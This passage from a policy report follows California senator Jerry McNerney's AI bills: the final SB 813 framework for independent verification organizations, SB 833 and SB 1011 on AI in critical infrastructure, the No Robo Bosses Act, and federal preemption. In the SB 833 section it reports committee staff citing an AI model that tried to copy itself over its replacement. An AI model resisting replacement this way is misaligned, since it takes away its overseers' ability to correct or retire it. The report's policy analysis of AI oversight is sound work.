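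The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records a decision to remove the "contingency language" that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405. One of McNerney's last changes, made on August 26, loosened the rules on financial dependence. The August 24 text barred an IVO from any financial dependence on a company it assessed, but the final law prohibits only operational and management dependence and deals with payment separately.

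The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Seven senators had opposed the January version. The final version probably met no opposition in the Senate because it required so little of anyone.

### What the law requires

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The criteria must cover whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the company it assesses.

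An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A company can still hire a more lenient IVO the next time, so the committee's earlier concern about competition for clients remains. That concern matters less now because a favorable report no longer blocks a lawsuit.

The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. This gives the industry the input that TechNet said it lacked in 2025.

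Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the IVO's standards and methods and any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not have to include the results of any assessment. MROs would have had to report combined results and the fixes they had ordered, so the public may learn less from IVOs than it would have from MROs.

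The law leaves other practical matters open:

- It tells the agency to prepare for designating IVOs but sets no date for the first designation.
- It gives an IVO no right to see a company's models or internal records, so access will depend on the contract between them.
- It provides no money and, unlike earlier versions, does not authorize fees.
- It does not include the legal protection for good-faith researchers that the governor's panel recommended.

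AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers a wider group of auditors. CIO Dive reported that its state registry, due in 2029, comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO is an auditor that can also assess the dangers of the AI itself.

### Support and opposition at the end

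Anthropic relied on this distinction in its letter to the legislature supporting the final bill. It argued that audits examine a company's controls, while IVOs can test what an advanced model can do and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted the state to go further. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models, with the power to block the release of unsafe ones. Anthropic saw SB 813 as a way to build up a supply of evaluators before such a rule arrived.

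Encode and Fathom were the only other supporters listed on the day of the final votes. OpenAI was not listed, although it had publicly backed an Illinois bill that requires audits.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, was the only listed opponent. It considered a state system premature while the field was still developing, and thought the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent. It also argued that companies could manage risk with tools they already used, such as impact assessments.

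The alliance's most specific objection was to the clause on lawsuits. If a court may consider an audit, a company without one may look careless, and voluntary audits could become expected in practice. The law partly addresses this by stating that failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. But the alliance was right that the clause is unclear. It applies to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", yet the law never requires the agency to publish a list of such standards. The phrase made more sense under the earlier plan for a commission to issue them.

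### Reasons to seek an assessment

SB 813 gives organizations a stronger reason to become IVOs than it gives companies that build or use AI to hire them. State recognition could attract clients to an IVO. An assessment may help a company in court, but it could also hurt the company's case by documenting a danger that the company then failed to fix. An assessment may also reassure customers, and Fathom argued that careful companies would gain a market advantage from it. This is plausible for companies selling to hospitals or banks, which have their own risks to manage, but less likely to persuade a company whose product is already popular.

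Compulsory audits would create much stronger demand, and they have begun to appear elsewhere. McNerney presented SB 813 as the nation's first framework of its kind, but Illinois went further the same year by requiring large developers of advanced AI to hire outside auditors annually. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have a federal center license IVOs and require large developers to use them. California could later add a similar requirement and rely on the IVOs it had already approved, which would make SB 813 much more important than it is on its own.

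In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney claimed that the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. The law does codify the general idea, but it makes independent evaluation available without ensuring it happens.

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Government Operations Agency then has one year to write the criteria. Newsom leaves office that same month, so his successor's administration will do most of the work.

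## McNerney's views on AI risk, jobs and federal preemption

Since returning to office, McNerney has explained his views on AI mostly in press releases, short interviews and statements to legislative committees. At first he raised general worries about safety and jobs. In September 2026 he said AI posed "real threats to humanity", and in December he proposed pausing the development of AI that improves itself.

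### Benefits and everyday harms

In Congress, McNerney named specific uses of AI he looked forward to, such as better medical diagnosis. In California, he has usually said only that AI has "tremendous potential to improve our lives" and then warned that it needs guardrails. He used that wording in January 2026 and again in July, when the Livermore Vine reported on his partnership with Bauer-Kahan. He also accepts that employers use AI to raise productivity and save money.

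He has tried to reassure California's AI industry. In March 2025 he promised that SB 813 would improve safety "while also not constraining California developers with endless red tape", according to his office's release *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

McNerney's office gave its fullest list of AI harms in a January 27, 2026 release, *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The list includes psychological harm to children, bias, cyber fraud, election tampering, misinformation, deepfakes and widespread job losses. The release also cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

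Most of these problems had already appeared in ordinary products. The list does not include biological weapons or AI models acting autonomously, although the first version of SB 813 required private certifiers to plan for both. That requirement is weak evidence of McNerney's own view because an outside group sponsored the bill.

### Statements about catastrophe

As a new state senator around the start of 2025, McNerney told a reporter he wanted to be sure that AI "doesn't act on its own in a way that would be destructive". He mentioned job losses before this concern, and did not say how destructive he thought AI could be. His office published an excerpt of the interview under the title *Lawmakers gear up for more debate on AI in the new session*.

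McNerney's language was much stronger in his September 9, 2026, statement on the signing of SB 813 than in July, when he had spoken only of "significant risks". He said news from that week had shown that the strongest systems, when combined with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), "pose real threats to humanity".

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office did not identify the news he meant. He may have meant the "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two advanced OpenAI models, described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But OpenAI had disclosed that incident in July, about seven weeks before he spoke.

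McNerney was due to speak about AI safety risks at the United Nations on September 24, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks*. A transcript might show what he meant by threats to humanity, but none appears to be public.

His next bills went much further than SB 813. They concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which can then speed up the next round with decreasing human involvement. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that he introduced a bill on December 7 to temporarily pause its development. A second bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators set up under an earlier bill, presumably the IVOs of SB 813. This would make oversight that is voluntary under SB 813 compulsory for at least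 some developers.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Senator Josh Becker introduced a related bill the same day. It would let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit research on the most advanced models when progress threatens security or developers' control of their systems.

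The Focal does not quote McNerney on his reasons. His bills show that he now wants to slow some AI research, but they do not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### SB 833 and control of critical infrastructure

SB 833, McNerney's 2025 bill on AI in critical infrastructure, had no outside sponsor, so it is a better guide to his own priorities than SB 813 or the No Robo Bosses Act. In February 2025 the bill was only a statement that the legislature intended to stop AI from planning or carrying out actions on critical infrastructure without human oversight.

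The full text followed in March and covered state agencies in charge of transportation, energy, food and agriculture, communications, emergency services or financial services. A person would have had to monitor each AI system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. Agencies would also have had to assess their systems each year for weaknesses, including any that could lead to "mass casualty events". The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on June 3, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

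In July McNerney added a reporting system that also covered private companies. They would have had to report deaths, disruptions lasting more than an hour, losses above $50,000 and other serious failures involving AI in critical infrastructure. The deadline was four hours if the public was still in urgent danger, and the penalty for late reports was up to $500 a week.

TechNet led the opposition, which included the California Chamber of Commerce and the California Bankers Association. They argued that companies would have to give the state trade secrets it might not be able to protect, and that officials could publish details of an incident before anyone had established the facts. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this dealt with the opponents' main concern (*SB 833*, 2025), and the committee approved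 the bill 15 to 0.

He also relaxed the approval rule. California's transportation department has tested AI that adjusts traffic signals as conditions change, and requiring a person to approve each adjustment would defeat the purpose. Under the amended bill, an agency's oversight staff could replace prior approval with periodic reviews if they found prior approval "substantially disruptive". This made sense for traffic signals, but it let each agency exempt itself from the main rule, and the fastest systems, which are the hardest for people to supervise, would have qualified most easily.

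The bill died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which put it on the suspense file in August 2025 and held it there on August 13, 2026. The record contains no reason, but cost is the most likely one. The committee's staff had estimated that agencies might spend tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need $4.6 million in the first year.

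SB 833 dealt with disasters as well as ordinary malfunctions, but McNerney said little about disasters when he argued for it. The privacy committee's staff wrote at length about AI escaping human control, with examples such as a model that tried to copy itself over its replacement. In his statement to the committee, McNerney complained of "inconsistent safety practices" and said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". He has said the same about SB 7 and SB 947, so the phrase does not show whether he was thinking of a faulty score or a system out of control. The bill's reference to mass casualties also had a precedent in state law, which already required a study of such threats from generative AI.

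He tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which would have required electric and gas utilities to test AI before using it and to keep people involved in high-risk decisions (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). A later version would have required the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities, to write the standards. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that McNerney moved the bill to the Senate's inactive file on May 28, two weeks after it cleared a committee. The record includes no reason for the move. His other 2026 legislation includes SB 1168, a law on data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on.

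### Workers managed by machines and workers replaced by them

McNerney's main labor law, SB 947, deals with the use of machines to manage workers. "No worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a machine," he said in a statement quoted in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026). The law would not stop a company from replacing its call center with chatbots, as long as its managers made that decision themselves.

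McNerney has claimed only modest benefits from human review. In June 2025, a reporter asked how the state could prevent managers from approving whatever the software recommended. He replied that there would always be potential for abuse, but that having a person involved "gives some sort of protection", according to Government Technology's *California Advances AI-Related 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

McNerney has also worried about AI replacing workers since his first months in the state Senate. At a town hall in 2025, he said one of his biggest concerns was "the possibility of it displacing jobs and leading to unemployment". Columnist Tim Hunt quoted the remark in the Pleasanton Weekly's *Senator backs legislation to regulate AI* and called it misguided. Hunt considered job losses certain and was more worried about government regulation.

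SB 1011 appears to be McNerney's only proposal that directly addresses AI replacing workers. As introduced, it required utilities to notify workers before giving AI a role and to offer retraining before laying anyone off. The state union federation and several unions, including utility workers' unions, backed it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1011*. Even if it had passed, it would have covered only one industry and delayed layoffs rather than prohibited them.

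On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed a measure requiring employers to give more information in layoff notices when technology eliminates jobs. Maxwell does not report how McNerney voted on it. Union leaders had asked for more and, in *Reining In Big Tech*, an article that McNerney's office excerpted, called AI's replacement of workers an existential threat to democracy. The excerpt quotes McNerney only on human control of AI. He does not appear to have said whether the state should limit the replacement of workers or compensate those who lose their jobs.

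### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can set a national standard, or it can bar states from regulating while adding little federal regulation. In 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also reducing federal control, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

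Republicans have tried several times since 2025 to do something similar for AI:

- **Tax-and-spending bill, 2025:** The House version included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate version would have withheld federal AI-infrastructure money from states that regulated AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the provision, a "clear rejection" in the view of Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*.
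- **Executive order and defense bill, late 2025:** House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, according to StateScoop's *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance*. The defense bill passed without preemption. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.
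- **Renewed efforts, 2026:** Supporters were still trying to revive the ten-year ban in February, when Scott Wiener called their approach "ham handed" in a speech covered by Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption law by early December 2026. McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that in September members were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

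### McNerney's response

McNerney expected the ban to return. A week after the Senate rejected it, he urged California legislators to write AI laws that could survive preemption (Wu, 2025, *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says*). McNerney said that if the president wanted something, "he can get this Congress to do it".

He also argued in January 2026, and again in September, that California must act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. By September, "unwilling" was no longer quite fair. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. One bipartisan House proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. But these were still proposals, and the safety agreement Trump reached with AI companies in September was voluntary.

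In January McNerney went further, saying that if Washington preempted state AI laws, "standards will be the only tool" left to make AI safe. This was an overstatement, because the 2025 ban had an exception for "generally applicable" laws, so people could probably still have sued a careless developer for negligence or an employer for discrimination. The SB 813 that Newsom signed is also weaker than the tool McNerney described, because it does not require the state to publish safety standards.

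### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies serve the whole country and should not have to follow different rules in each state. David Sacks, then Trump's technology adviser, warned in 2025 of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* objects that California's size gives its laws too much influence elsewhere. McNerney has presented that influence as an advantage, telling the town hall that his bills would "set a standard for regulation across the nation".

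The argument is strongest for rules on building advanced models, because a company may sell the same model in every state. It is weaker for SB 947, which governs how employers treat workers in California, a matter states have long regulated. It also does little to justify the 2025 ban, which would have removed state rules without creating national ones.

Some Democrats would accept preemption under certain conditions. Representative Ted Lieu of California said he could support it if Congress first set a reasonable standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). McNerney does not appear to have said whether he would give up his state laws for strong federal ones.

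### What a federal law might reach

The effect of federal preemption on McNerney's two laws would depend on its wording. The 2025 ban covered state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". SB 947 regulates how employers use automated decision systems, so the ban would probably have blocked its rules on review and notice. An exception for general laws would not have protected those rules much, because they apply only when an employer uses such a system.

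SB 813 would have been safer from federal preemption because it places no duties on AI companies. Its clause on using audits as evidence in lawsuits is harder to classify, since it applies only to AI but does not restrict how anyone builds or uses AI. A federal licensing system for evaluators, like the one in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, could still displace California's if Congress made it exclusive.

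McNerney's proposed pause on self-improving AI would be much more vulnerable to federal preemption than either law, because it would directly restrict the development of AI models. The 2025 ban was written to prevent this kind of state rule.
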